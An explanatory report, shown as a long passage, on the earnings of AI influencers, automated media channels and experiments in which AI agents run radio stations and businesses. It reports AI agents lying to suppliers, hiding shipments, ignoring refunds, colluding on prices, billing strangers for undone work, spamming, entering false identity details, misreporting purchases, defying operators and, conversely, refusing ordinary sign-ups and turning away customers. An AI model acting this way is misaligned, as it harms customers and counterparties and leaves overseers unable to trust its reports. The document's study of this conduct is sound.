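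None of the incomes in this section comes from audited accounts. The most quoted is Aitana López's. *Business Insider* reported in 2023 that she earned up to $11,000 in a month, and other outlets have given figures from €4,000 to about $17,000. Rijo notes that all of these figures trace back to the agency. Kandangwa gives more than $11,600 a month for 2023, which implies a regular income, whereas "up to" describes only the best month. An agency looking for clients has an obvious reason to mention its best month. Twelve months at $11,600 would come to about $139,000, and twelve at €4,000 would come to €48,000. Either sum has to cover the wages of the people who make the pictures.

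Brud, the company behind Lil Miquela, reached a reported valuation of $125 million before Dapper Labs, which sells digital collectibles, bought it in 2021. That valuation reflects investors' expectations for the company and doesn't show what the character earned.

Emily Hart's operator, a 22-year-old who goes by Sam, claimed to make a "few thousand dollars a month" from the AI influencer, according to ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026). Sam posted right-wing slogans as Hart to attract older American men, and her followers reportedly paid for T-shirts and for AI-generated nudes on Fanvue. He said the work took 30 to 50 minutes a day, according to Mediaite's *Indian Man Made Enough Money for Med School After Tricking Dumb Republicans*. At $3,000 a month and 40 minutes a day, he would have made about $150 an hour.

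The figure is Sam's own, but it isn't hard to believe. Two hundred subscribers at $10 a month would bring in $2,000 before the site took its cut. No income has come to light for Bindi Raye, but 200 people would be only one in 400 of her followers. (The $10 price is a guess.)

Claims from people who sell courses deserve less trust. Indicator's *This network of AI thirst traps repeatedly promoted a gambling website* notes that side-hustle sellers heavily promote the move from Instagram to Fanvue. A seller who sold 1,000 copies of a $50 guide would take in $50,000, even if the persona in the advertisement never earned anything. More impressive claims will probably sell more copies, so sellers have a reason to exaggerate claims that buyers can't check.

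The claim can also be true and still mislead. If a thousand people try the method and one has a very good month, that person can advertise with a screenshot of the earnings. It is also a little odd to train competitors if the business is so profitable, although an operator who expects the market to fill up anyway might sensibly collect course fees too. The market may already be full, as Indicator suggests that a glut of these accounts is pushing their operators into other sources of income, including promoting a gambling site.

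Success stories about AI influencers may themselves be AI-generated. Tom's Guide's *If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?* reports that AI-generated stories of young millionaires are flooding social media. It opens with Mira, an AI influencer who supposedly gets 30 million views a week and $6,500 from an energy drink company for one post.

Sponsorship on that scale is probably unusual. Briefly's *How Fake AI Influencers Generate Real Cash* cites a study by Collabstr, an influencer advertising marketplace, covering 40,000 advertisers and 100,000 creators. In it, 86 percent of respondents did not want to work with virtual influencers. The share among advertisers alone could well be lower, because creators compete with AI personas for the same budgets. Still, reluctance among sponsors would help explain why so many operators seek subscribers instead.

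### The defence that the character is fiction

An operator can reply that inventing a persona is no more a lie than inventing a narrator for a novel, and that followers who came for pictures or a story got them. Moore considers a version of this argument, in which most people who watch Alabama's sorority hopefuls will never meet them, so the relationship takes place entirely on a screen whether or not the student is real.

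Letting the audience decide seems right to me, at least for free entertainment that people recognize as AI, if it doesn't replace or hide anything.

Janie's regular viewers kept watching after they worked out that she was an AI, and one said to Moore that she had been "more invested in this than any real life influencer". Moore still favours disclosure. She argues that people value creative work partly for the thought and care they believe went into it, and that hiding the AI takes advantage of that belief. By comparison, she would happily buy a reproduction of a painting as long as she wasn't expecting the original.

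The defence is weaker when followers pay. Someone who buys nude pictures from Emily Hart does receive them, but a subscription to a page like hers also seems to offer the attention of a particular woman, who does not exist. If the subscriber sends a message, the operator or a language model replies. Unlike a novel, whose readers know that the narrator is invented, Hart's and Raye's profiles presented them as real women.

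The number of subscribers who were fooled is uncertain. The men who kept complimenting Bindi Raye after the exposure may have missed the news, disbelieved it or not cared. Indicator found that the operators appeared to have manipulated their Fanvue profiles to partly conceal that the content was AI-generated. Fanvue permits such content, so they were probably hiding it from customers, which suggests they thought customers would mind.

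Product recommendations are the part of an AI influencer's content that is hardest to defend as fiction. An official at the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, pointed out in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) that a virtual persona cannot have used a product or felt its benefits. According to In Full Transparency's *FYI*, Baddie Betty, a virtual "82-year-old" with 745,000 Instagram followers, displays products that brands have allegedly sent her, including some from Mermade Hair. Unlike her dating advice, which might be good whoever wrote it, her opinion of a hair product is worthless because she cannot have tried it.

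## How do automated video, podcast and radio channels work?

On an *automated channel*, software makes and posts most of the videos, podcasts or broadcasts. Unlike a virtual influencer, the channel doesn't need loyal followers who recognize it, because people mostly find its work in a feed or a search and may never notice its name. An operator can therefore run many channels at once and expect most of them to do badly.

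### The production line

The first step is choosing a subject. Inception Point AI, a podcast company, uses AI tools that track what people are searching for on Google and social media, according to India Weekly. TikTok operators often copy a format that is already going viral. They can also buy ready-made ideas. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group AI Forensics, describes Yapper.so, a website with a catalogue of supposedly viral scenes and pre-written instructions for the video model.

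A language model can then write the script, and a speech program reads it out. Making the pictures is harder because video models mostly produce clips of five to ten seconds. The vast majority of the TikTok videos in the study were five to eight seconds long, but TikTok's main payment programme requires at least a minute, so an operator who wants to be paid has to join six or more clips. Some operators pad a shorter video instead. One video told a 35-second story about a cat rescuing children buried under cement, then repeated the story with another version of the same clips.

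The operator then uploads the posts, sees which ones draw views, and makes more like them. Active accounts in the study posted about once a day on average, though one posted 70 times in a single day. About two-thirds of the accounts kept to one subject and format, and most of what the ten most-viewed accounts posted came from the same instructions or a slightly edited version. Operators also welcome hostile comments, because they count as engagement. An operator named Garilao, whose AI video channel has nearly 600,000 subscribers, told NPR (2025) that it used to bother him when people called his work "AI slop" (low-quality AI-generated material). He now gives those comments a heart and thanks people for them.

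Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this a person still does by hand. AI Forensics calls these accounts "agentic", but an earlier study, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), applied the term to any account whose ten latest posts were all AI-generated. That would include an account whose owner personally made every clip with AI tools. The label doesn't mean that an AI agent runs the account or that software decided to leave off the disclosure.

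### Why weak channels can pay

The *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, estimates what the most popular AI-made YouTube channels earn. It puts the most-viewed channel's earnings at $4.25 million on 2.07 billion views, or about $2 per thousand views. This figure is the midpoint of a range from Social Blade, a website that estimates channels' income from their view counts, and not a record of payments.

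The table combines that rate with prices that Stanusch and colleagues collected for three video models in late 2025.

| Video model | Price per second | Cost of one minute | Views needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.5 fast (Alibaba) | $0.08 | $4.80 | 2,400 |
| Veo 3 fast (Google) | $0.15 | $9.00 | 4,500 |
| Veo 3 (Google) | $0.40 | $24.00 | 12,000 |

Suppose an operator has 100 channels, and each posts one video a day that costs $4.80 to make and gets 3,000 views. Each video earns $6, so each channel makes a profit of $1.20 a day, or $36 a month. Hardly anyone would run a single channel by hand for that, but 100 channels make $3,600 a month, and if software does nearly all the work, adding another channel takes little extra effort. A video that cost a human crew $200 to make would lose $194 on the same number of views.

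Real views are much less even, which helps the operator. If 30 of the month's 3,000 videos got 500,000 views each and the rest got 500, the operator would still make about $18,600, even though 99 percent of the videos would lose money. The TikTok accounts show a roughly similar pattern. Posting more was only weakly correlated with getting more views (a coefficient of 0.20), and no account was in the top ten for both posts and views.

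The example's weak point is its assumption that every channel gets paid. Of the 354 TikTok accounts that Stanusch and colleagues monitored, 129 had enough followers for the payment programme, 89 of those also had enough recent views, and 62 of the 89 had made at least one video longer than a minute. Only 13 percent of the posts were eligible for payment. So most weak channels on TikTok probably earn nothing from TikTok itself.

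Operators don't lose much money either. The study estimated that generating 10,289 of the videos cost between $8,100 and $25,800, or roughly $0.80 to $2.50 each, and that no operator spent more than $1,237. Some operators tried to make money in other ways. 38 accounts promoted AI tools or courses in their profiles, and 12 accounts posted advertisements. Two of those 12 switched to selling health supplements, and their views fell steeply.

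### How many there are

AI Forensics reported finding 354 TikTok accounts with more than 43,000 posts and 4.5 billion views. The researchers opened a new account in Italy and trained its feed for two hours a day over three days by watching AI-generated videos to the end and skipping everything else. They then listed the accounts TikTok had shown them. This method is good for finding automated channels but poor for estimating how common they are, because TikTok was recommending videos to an account that seemed to like AI-generated content. It also skewed the sample towards subjects the researchers had already watched, including sexualized pictures of women.

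The 4.5 billion views appear to be a running total, since only 9,898 of the 43,798 posts date from the month of monitoring, August 13 to September 13, 2025. The project's web page, AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025), mentions the views alongside that month, so they are easy to misread as a monthly figure. The most-viewed account got 98 million views that month.

Fifty-five percent of the posts had no AI label or other disclosure. About 10 percent of operators disclosed every time, and about 30 percent never did. The rest disclosed inconsistently, which looks more like indifference than a plan to deceive.

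The earlier AI Forensics study is a better guide to what an ordinary user might see. In June 2025, AI Forensics searched TikTok in Spain, Germany and Poland for hashtags such as #history, #health and #trump, and checked the top 30 results by eye. About a quarter contained AI-generated pictures, and over 80 percent of those came from accounts that posted nothing else. The share varied a lot by subject, so different hashtags could have given a very different total.

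In October 2025, Kapwing went through the top 100 trending YouTube channels in every country and picked out the AI-made ones by hand. The 11 it found in South Korea had 8.45 billion views in total. One of these, Three Minutes Wisdom, mostly shows cute pets defeating wild animals and had 2.02 billion views from about 140 videos, an average of more than 14 million each. The most-viewed of all the AI-made channels it found was India's Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations.

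Kapwing surveyed trending channels, so its results can't show how many others failed. It also doesn't know whether the successful channels were getting paid, and says only that they may be making millions if they are earning from their views. Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts, or 21 percent, were AI-generated. Its higher figure, 33 percent, is for "brainrot", meaning compulsive nonsense, which people can make without AI.

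In a later Kapwing test, from 2026, nearly 60 percent of the first 500 videos on new TikTok users' feeds were AI-generated junk, according to The Executive Brief's *TikTok serves nearly 60% AI slop to new accounts, Kapwing study finds*. That is almost three times the YouTube figure, but the difference could be due to the platform as much as to the passage of time.

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes one network of more than two dozen channels. They used synthetic hosts and automated narration to imitate news reports, and sometimes included events that never happened. The network had close to 2 million subscribers and about 1,000 views per subscriber, so most of its audience probably arrived through recommendations and searches.

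### Podcasts at a dollar an episode

Inception Point AI publishes about 3,000 podcast episodes a week. Semafor's *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (2025) reports that each episode takes about an hour to generate and costs $1. The company has about 50 AI hosts, including a nature presenter called Nigel Thistledown and a food expert called Claire Delish. Indicator found 4,749 of its shows on Spreaker, a podcast hosting platform that automatically places advertisements in them.

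Those names are a hint that the hosts aren't real, but not every show says so. Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week* describes a randomly chosen show about knitting, hosted by Lila "Crafty" Walker. The show didn't disclose that it was AI, but listeners had worked it out and said so in their reviews.

Podnews also reports that the company has four content staff. Each would have to handle 750 episodes a week, or one about every three minutes in a 40-hour week, so they can't be listening to most episodes before release. The stated cost of $1 per episode probably also leaves out wages. If the four earned $1,500 a week each, their pay alone would add $2 per episode.

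The company says an episode becomes profitable after about 20 listeners, though Bloomberg's *Startup CEO Vows to Keep Mass Publishing AI Podcasts* (2025) gives the figure as 20 impressions (single showings of an ad). Recovering $1 from 20 impressions requires $50 per thousand impressions, which is 25 times the rate implied by Kapwing's estimates for video. The claim is easier to believe if it means 20 listeners who each hear several ads. With three ads each, about $17 per thousand would be enough. The podcast scholar McHugh points out that an ad at the start of a show counts even if the listener stops listening within two minutes.

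TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* reports 12 million lifetime downloads and 400,000 subscribers for the network. That is about 2,500 downloads for each of the 4,749 shows that Indicator counted. At 5 cents per download, the rate implied by the break-even claim, the whole network would have earned about $600,000 and the average show roughly $126, too little to justify a human presenter's time.

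Inception Point alone launched 325 podcasts on one Tuesday, almost a fifth of all new shows that day, according to Podnews' *A podcast listener drowning in a sea of AI-generated shows*. In one 24-hour period, the Podcast Index, a public directory, classed 45.7 percent of new shows as potentially AI-made and 44.6 percent as likely legitimate. The Verge Today's *It's not just music, AI is threatening to overtake human podcasters, too* quotes a lower figure from Bloomberg, 4,243 of 10,871 new shows, or 39 percent, over about nine days. The directory uses AI to spot AI-made shows, and both figures cover only new shows, many of which may never find an audience.

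Other directories delete such shows. The search engine Listen Notes removed more than 63,000 "AI-generated fake podcasts" in 13 months, according to Barrett Media (2026), and recorded only 7,967 new podcasts in all of May 2026. That is fewer than the Podcast Index added in those nine days. Podcasting may appear to be booming or shrinking largely because of whether a directory counts automated shows.

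### The presenter from the finance department

The best-documented case in radio involved a large licensed broadcaster and very little automation. From November 2024, CADA, a Sydney hip-hop station, broadcast a four-hour weekday show called *Workdays with Thy*. The show's web page said "Thy will be playing you the hottest tracks from around the world" and included a photograph of a young woman, but no surname or biography. Neither the show nor the website mentioned AI. According to *Thy Has Been on the Radio for Six Months* (Geraets, 2025), the show reached at least 72,000 people in one month's ratings.

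Stephanie Coombes, a journalist who writes the newsletter The Carpet, got a tip that a broadcaster named Thy didn't exist. *Meet Thy* reports that Coombes found no social media accounts for Thy, which is unusual for a young broadcaster, and no announcement of her hiring in any trade publication. Colleagues had never heard of her, and her name wasn't on the company's intranet. Her photograph appeared online only twice, both times on company websites.

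Coombes then listened to the show, and Thy didn't speak once. In recordings of earlier programmes, a rather mechanical voice announced the coming songs just before the hour. On one day it said "old school Beyonce" and on the next "old school David Guetta". Coombes separated the voice from the music and compared the two announcements, and the delivery sounded identical.

The *Australian Financial Review* confirmed the story in April 2025. The station's owner, ARN, had used ElevenLabs software to clone the voice of an employee in its finance department. In *'Tokenistic and backwards'* (Lee, 2025), ARN said that Thy was the employee's real name, that the photograph was also hers, and that she was "very much involved". It did not say whether it had paid her. An ARN technology manager had boasted on LinkedIn, in a post he later deleted, that Thy "sounds real" and "has fans".

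Accounts differ on who wrote Thy's words. radioinfo reported that AI generated the content as well as the voice. The Carpet's *Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed* says that a person had to type every sentence, turn it into an audio file and load it into the station's playback system. If that is right, Thy was much less automated than the stations that Andon Labs handed over to AI agents. Coombes estimated that a casual presenter would have cost about 35,000 Australian dollars a year and suspected that the ElevenLabs contract cost about as much, so Thy may have saved little money.

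ARN called the show a trial that had "reinforced the unique value that personalities bring". Teresa Lim, vice president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, asked for an apology and for labels on all AI-generated programmes. She was also angry that the only presenter on ARN's main stations who appeared to be Asian was synthetic.

The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), said at the time that broadcasters had no obligation to disclose AI. It has since registered an industry code that, from July 1, 2026, requires stations to tell listeners when a synthetic voice hosts a regular programme or a news broadcast (ACMA, *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules*, 2026). The rule does not cover advertisements, weather or traffic reports, according to AAP (2026). It also does not specify where the notice must appear. The radio analyst Cridland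 (*New Australian broadcast rules*, 2026) thinks a station could comply by mentioning the AI on a hard-to-find page of its website.

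## Can an AI agent run an entertainment business by itself?

AI agents can keep a radio station on air for months, run a simulated shop at a profit and make a few sales to real customers. But no well-documented case shows an agent running a profitable entertainment business by itself. The most direct test so far is a radio experiment by Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses to see how they do.

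### Four stations and one sponsor

Andon Labs gave Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok a radio station each. According to The Decoder, all four started with the same instructions and $20, and each controlled its own music, schedule, finances and contact with listeners. They were also supposed to make money, which meant finding sponsors. The stations ran for six months.

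In that time, the Gemini station sold one month of advertising to a start-up for $45. Even with only one sponsor at a time, four stations could have sold 24 months between them. Several other deals fell through. The $45 didn't cover the $80 Andon Labs had given the stations, let alone the cost of running the models. The Grok station claimed to have deals with "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors", which didn't exist.

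Three of the four presenters began to behave very strangely. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, fixated on a shooting by US immigration agents in Minneapolis. It named the victim on air, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. Andon Labs thinks the choice of event was probably arbitrary, and that different news would have led to the same behaviour about another cause. The presenter then took up trade unions, began to question its own working conditions and tried to quit. Andon Labs sent it automated messages of encouragement, but it treated them as messages from an authority figure and became more defiant.

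Gemini 3.1 Pro was at first the best presenter of the four, with a warm and natural style. After 96 hours it was pairing historical disasters with jokey songs, such as a cyclone that killed 500,000 people with Pitbull's "Timber". Later it adopted corporate jargon, using the phrase "Stay in the manifest" up to 229 times a day. The phrase appeared in 99 percent of its broadcasts for 84 days in a row. Andon Labs called the result "unbearable to listen to", but Gemini's station was the only one that found a sponsor.

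Grok read out pieces of formatting code, and one of its segments consisted entirely of the word "post". It also repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days, roughly 40,000 times. In May 2026 Andon Labs switched the station to Grok 4.3, which sounded more human than before when it spoke, but only about 3 percent of its 5,404 messages contained anything to say on air.

The GPT station had none of these problems. It wrote slow, varied prose, mentioned producers and release years, and mostly avoided politics. It didn't sell any advertising either, so staying coherent was not enough to make money.

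Some of these results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. The Claude station has run on Opus 4.7 since April and is apparently more stable. Andon Labs also blames the poor sales partly on the simple software around the models, and has moved the stations to the fuller set-up it uses for its shop and café. A human presenter with $20 and an unknown internet station might not have sold much more. Because the stations were openly AI, the experiment tests whether agents can earn money, but not whether they would hide that they are AI or whether hiding it would help them sell.

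### A year in a simulated shop

An agent's performance is easier to measure when it runs a shop, because there is a bank balance to check. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an account of a real vending business in the company's office, calls such a business a good preliminary test of an AI's ability to "manage and acquire economic resources". An agent paid by its audience would need the same ability once the money arrived.

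In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It starts with $500 and one machine in San Francisco, and tries to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Otherwise, the score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

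A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent has to keep track of its plans for a long time. The radio presenters were bad at this. According to Andon Labs, the highest-scoring models use their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices.

Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The table compares this estimate with the balances of several models. The first two models were among the leaders in mid-2026. The other balances come from the September 2026 leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 24, 2026).

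| Model | Average final balance | Share of human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |

The balances don't include the cost of running the model, which is $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. If the customers were real, Astra would make a profit of about $14,205 and Sol about $13,824 after subtracting that cost and the starting $500, so the cheaper model earns nearly as much.

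The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would need almost five more years to reach the human figure of $63,000, though progress may well speed up. The human figure is less certain than the models' scores because it is an estimate of what a good strategy could earn. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said he didn't think humans could do much better than AI at running the real vending machine at Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. But the real machine may be an easier business than the simulated one, where suppliers sometimes try to cheat.

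### Lies to suppliers, and refunds that never came

Several models made part of their money dishonestly. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. By that standard, the Grok station's imaginary sponsors may have been a mistake rather than a lie.

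Claude Opus 5.5 told a supplier that it was paying a competitor $1.00 for a soda. It was actually paying $1.35, and the competitor had refused to go as low as $1.00. The supplier matched the false price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices. It also said it had bought from that supplier for months, when it had been about three weeks.

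Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers too, and added to its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

Customers also did badly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run vending machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in one run Claude reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

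Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its arena games, even though it once recognized that this could break US competition law. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found price-fixing cartels in 9 of Claude Fable 5's 12 runs in other business simulations.

Dishonesty doesn't seem to be necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and never lied. But agents have little reason to be honest, because their instructions make the final bank balance the only measure of success. An operator who gave an agent a YouTube channel and told it to maximize income would create a similar incentive, with viewers and sponsors in place of suppliers. The vending agents' lies were about prices and deals, though, and the victims were simulated, so they don't show that the agents would hide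 being AI from an audience.

### When the customers are real

Agents have done much worse with real money. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned nothing, spent about $360 on real transactions and about $2,800 on running the models, and sent 2,797 spam emails.

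Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, behaved worst. It sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe instead. It billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided all the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News and sent them spam until one of them complained in public. Muse, Meta's model, put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row.

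A more careful test at the end of November 2026 had better results. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 businesses that agents thought up and ran themselves, from same-day funeral programmes to translation. All 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ran five each. Each business had $1,000 in capital, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take payments. The agents were not allowed to send unsolicited messages or sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

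| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did very little business. It spent little on advertising and applied a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable 5.2 sold much more, with revenue of $697.91, but it spent about $1,711 to earn that.

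All 12 sales came from Google ads. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with a typical 4 percent for businesses run by humans. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to break even, assuming the extra customers cost nothing to serve. That calculation leaves out the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish.

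An entertainer with a following has an advantage over these businesses, since followers come back without a new ad each time. But building a following takes far longer than 77 hours. The experiment therefore shows how agents do without an audience, and its results are little help in predicting how an agent would do with 100,000 subscribers.

### Agents that email strangers for $20

In late summer 2026, journalists at the technology site Futurism began getting emails from AI agents asking for money. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than a dozen arrived in six weeks. The agents came from iLands, a company that calls itself a "user-generated agent network". Some offered to write articles, others to check facts, and one offered the chance to "name any street on Earth".

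The agents identified themselves as AI in the subject lines of their emails, but they all had human names. One of them, Yun, had a profile picture of what looked like an Asian child of perhaps ten or twelve. Yun wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform, and that nobody had ordered its services in 26 days. It described looking for work as "a survival mechanic", because each action used up some of its budget for running the model.

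The names look to Tangermann like an attempt to win sympathy. It isn't clear whether a person or an agent chose Yun's name and picture, which matters for deciding who was being manipulative. Agents sometimes get their names from people, as in Vending-Bench, where Andon Labs' instructions call the agent Charles Paxton. Yun's need to earn also depends on how iLands set up the budget, so its plea is weak evidence that the model itself wanted to survive.

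Yun behaved better than Qwen 3.8 in one respect, because it didn't pitch to a publication that had a policy against AI-written work. But the work it offered had almost no market value. As Tangermann points out, an editor who wanted AI-generated articles could get them from ChatGPT for free. Any agent that tries to sell songs, stories or videos one at a time faces the same problem. Operators of automated channels avoid it by giving the material away and earning from ads, but this requires many views.

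### Truth Terminal's fortune

The usual example of an AI entertainer that became rich is Truth Terminal, an openly AI account on X that posts crude jokes and mock-religious prophecies. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand developer, launched it in 2024. He built it by training a version of Meta's Llama model on data that included conversations between AI models about an invented religion based on an obscene internet picture.

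Truth Terminal's first large sum was a gift of $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, who sent it in the summer of 2024 after exchanging messages with the account on X. That October, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT, named after the account's invented religion. Truth Terminal endorsed it, traders rushed to buy it, and people sent tokens to the account's wallet hoping for more publicity. The account's holdings were soon worth more than $1 million on paper, and news reports called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire. The market value of all GOAT tokens passed $1 billion in November but later fell by more than 90 percent.

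The model's posts attracted the audience that made the token worth promoting, but people made most of the other decisions. Ayrey reviewed the posts before they went out and controlled the wallet, Andreessen decided to give the money, and a stranger created the token. Speculators set its price, mostly betting that somebody else would pay more, so the price is a poor measure of what the jokes were worth. A large holding is also hard to turn into cash, because selling it pushes down the price.

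Truth Terminal shows that an AI persona can attract money without a product, a sponsor or a business plan. The posts cost little to make, and once the account was famous, other people had their own reasons to send it money. But many AI accounts posted strange jokes in 2024 and hardly any made large sums, so Truth Terminal's success does not establish a method that an agent could repeat.

### Neuro-sama has a human partner

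Neuro-sama earns money in a more ordinary way, from returning viewers. The streamer's 162,000 subscribers in January 2026 would have brought in about $405,000 a month if the channel kept $2.50 from each subscription. That share is a guess, and the subscriber count was unusually high after the record Hype Train. Four AI radio stations made $45 in six months. Both projects were openly AI, so disclosure can't explain the difference in earnings.

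Neuro-sama's success is probably due in large part to its developer, Vedal. He writes and improves the software, often appears on the stream to argue with Neuro-sama, and arranges appearances with human streamers. Viewers are partly watching the relationship between the two. Vedal also deals with the consequences when something goes wrong. In January 2023, Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks after Neuro-sama made remarks that included doubting the Holocaust, and he strengthened the filters on what it could say.

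Neuro-sama had also been streaming for three years by the start of 2026, while the radio stations had been broadcasting for six months. It is unclear what would happen to the channel if Vedal stopped appearing and left the model to run it alone for a year. Some fans would surely stay. The radio experiment suggests the character might drift, although a newer model with better software might stay consistent much longer.

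### What people still do

Making the material is now the easy part. Agents can write and broadcast all day, build a website, answer email and buy ads. They can also delegate work to people. Lichtenberg reports that an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. When an Andon Labs café needed a barista, the agent in charge posted the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made the offers. An entertainment agent could presumably hire a video editor or a singer in the same way.

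Agents are less reliable when many people want something at once. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested Vendo, an Andon Labs agent meant to buy things for attendees. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before. The items arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. A popular streamer may face thousands of comments in an evening, though most don't need an answer.

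Agents also struggle to judge whether their own shows are any good. The Grok station repeated its weather message for 84 days, which a human station manager would have noticed within an hour. In the radio experiment, people at Andon Labs judged the broadcasts and replaced the models. Automated video channels partly avoid this problem because an agent could copy whatever gets the most views without judging quality itself, so a channel of short videos is probably a more promising business for an agent than a radio station.

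The remaining obstacle is identity. Luna's two workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, whose platform supplied the 15 businesses with bank accounts at the start. Even so, the agents got stuck on sign-up forms. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Fable 5.2 would not enter a made-up birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". Gemini 4 Neon, the most independent of the three, twice entered one and finished tasks that the other two passed to a human.

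An agent that discloses it is an AI needs a person to open its accounts, but one that lies can sometimes open them itself. The need for a person is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because opening an account and passing an identity check might take someone an hour, after which the agent could do nearly all the daily work. Michael Smith paid people to open thousands of accounts for his streaming bots, and an agent with some money could try to do the same.

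## Do AI systems themselves hide what they are?

AI models playing a character often don't mention that they are AI, and sometimes claim to be human. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people wrote the character. There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI agent deciding on its own to hide what it is from an audience to earn money.

### Three causes of a false answer

Suppose a fan privately messages Mia, a synthetic singer, to ask whether she is a real person, and a language model replies, "Of course I am." The reply has three possible explanations, which call for different remedies.

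When a model claims to be human, its operator may have told it to. The model is then doing what Michael Smith's representatives did when they insisted that he was the human author of his songs. The operator is mostly to blame, though the model's developer also chose to allow the claim.

Or the operator may have written only that the model is Mia, a 23-year-old from Leeds, without considering what it should do if somebody asks whether it is an AI. The model then keeps playing Mia even when a fan asks sincerely. Role-play isn't dishonest when both sides know about it, and many people who chat with AI characters want them to stay in character. But a fan who is playing along may ask in exactly the same words as one who really wants to know.

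The remaining possibility is that nobody told the model to play a human, and it hides that it is an AI because doing so earns more money or a larger audience. It might work this out for itself, much as some of the Vending-Bench agents lied to suppliers about prices. Or its training might have reinforced whatever replies kept fans subscribed, without the model reasoning about deception at all. Safety researchers worry most about this possibility because there is no instruction that someone could remove to stop the behavior.

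Someone who controls the model can find out why it gives false answers about being an AI, though a fan can't. If the false answers stop when the operator's instruction is removed, the instruction was the cause. If they stop when the model stays in character but is allowed to answer honestly, the cause was role-play. To find out whether a model hides for profit, a tester would keep the instructions the same and change whether hiding earns money.

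### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. It ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the rules at the top, which mostly concern serious harm. OpenAI's own system messages rank next, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, and then instructions from the user. The operator of an AI persona would normally count as a developer.

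The October 2025 version says that the assistant should not lie or pretend to be human. Both rules are defaults that a developer or user can override, but only explicitly. A prompt that merely describes a human singer arguably shouldn't be enough to make the model deny being an AI. Taken by themselves, though, the two rules would let an operator explicitly instruct the model to deny it.

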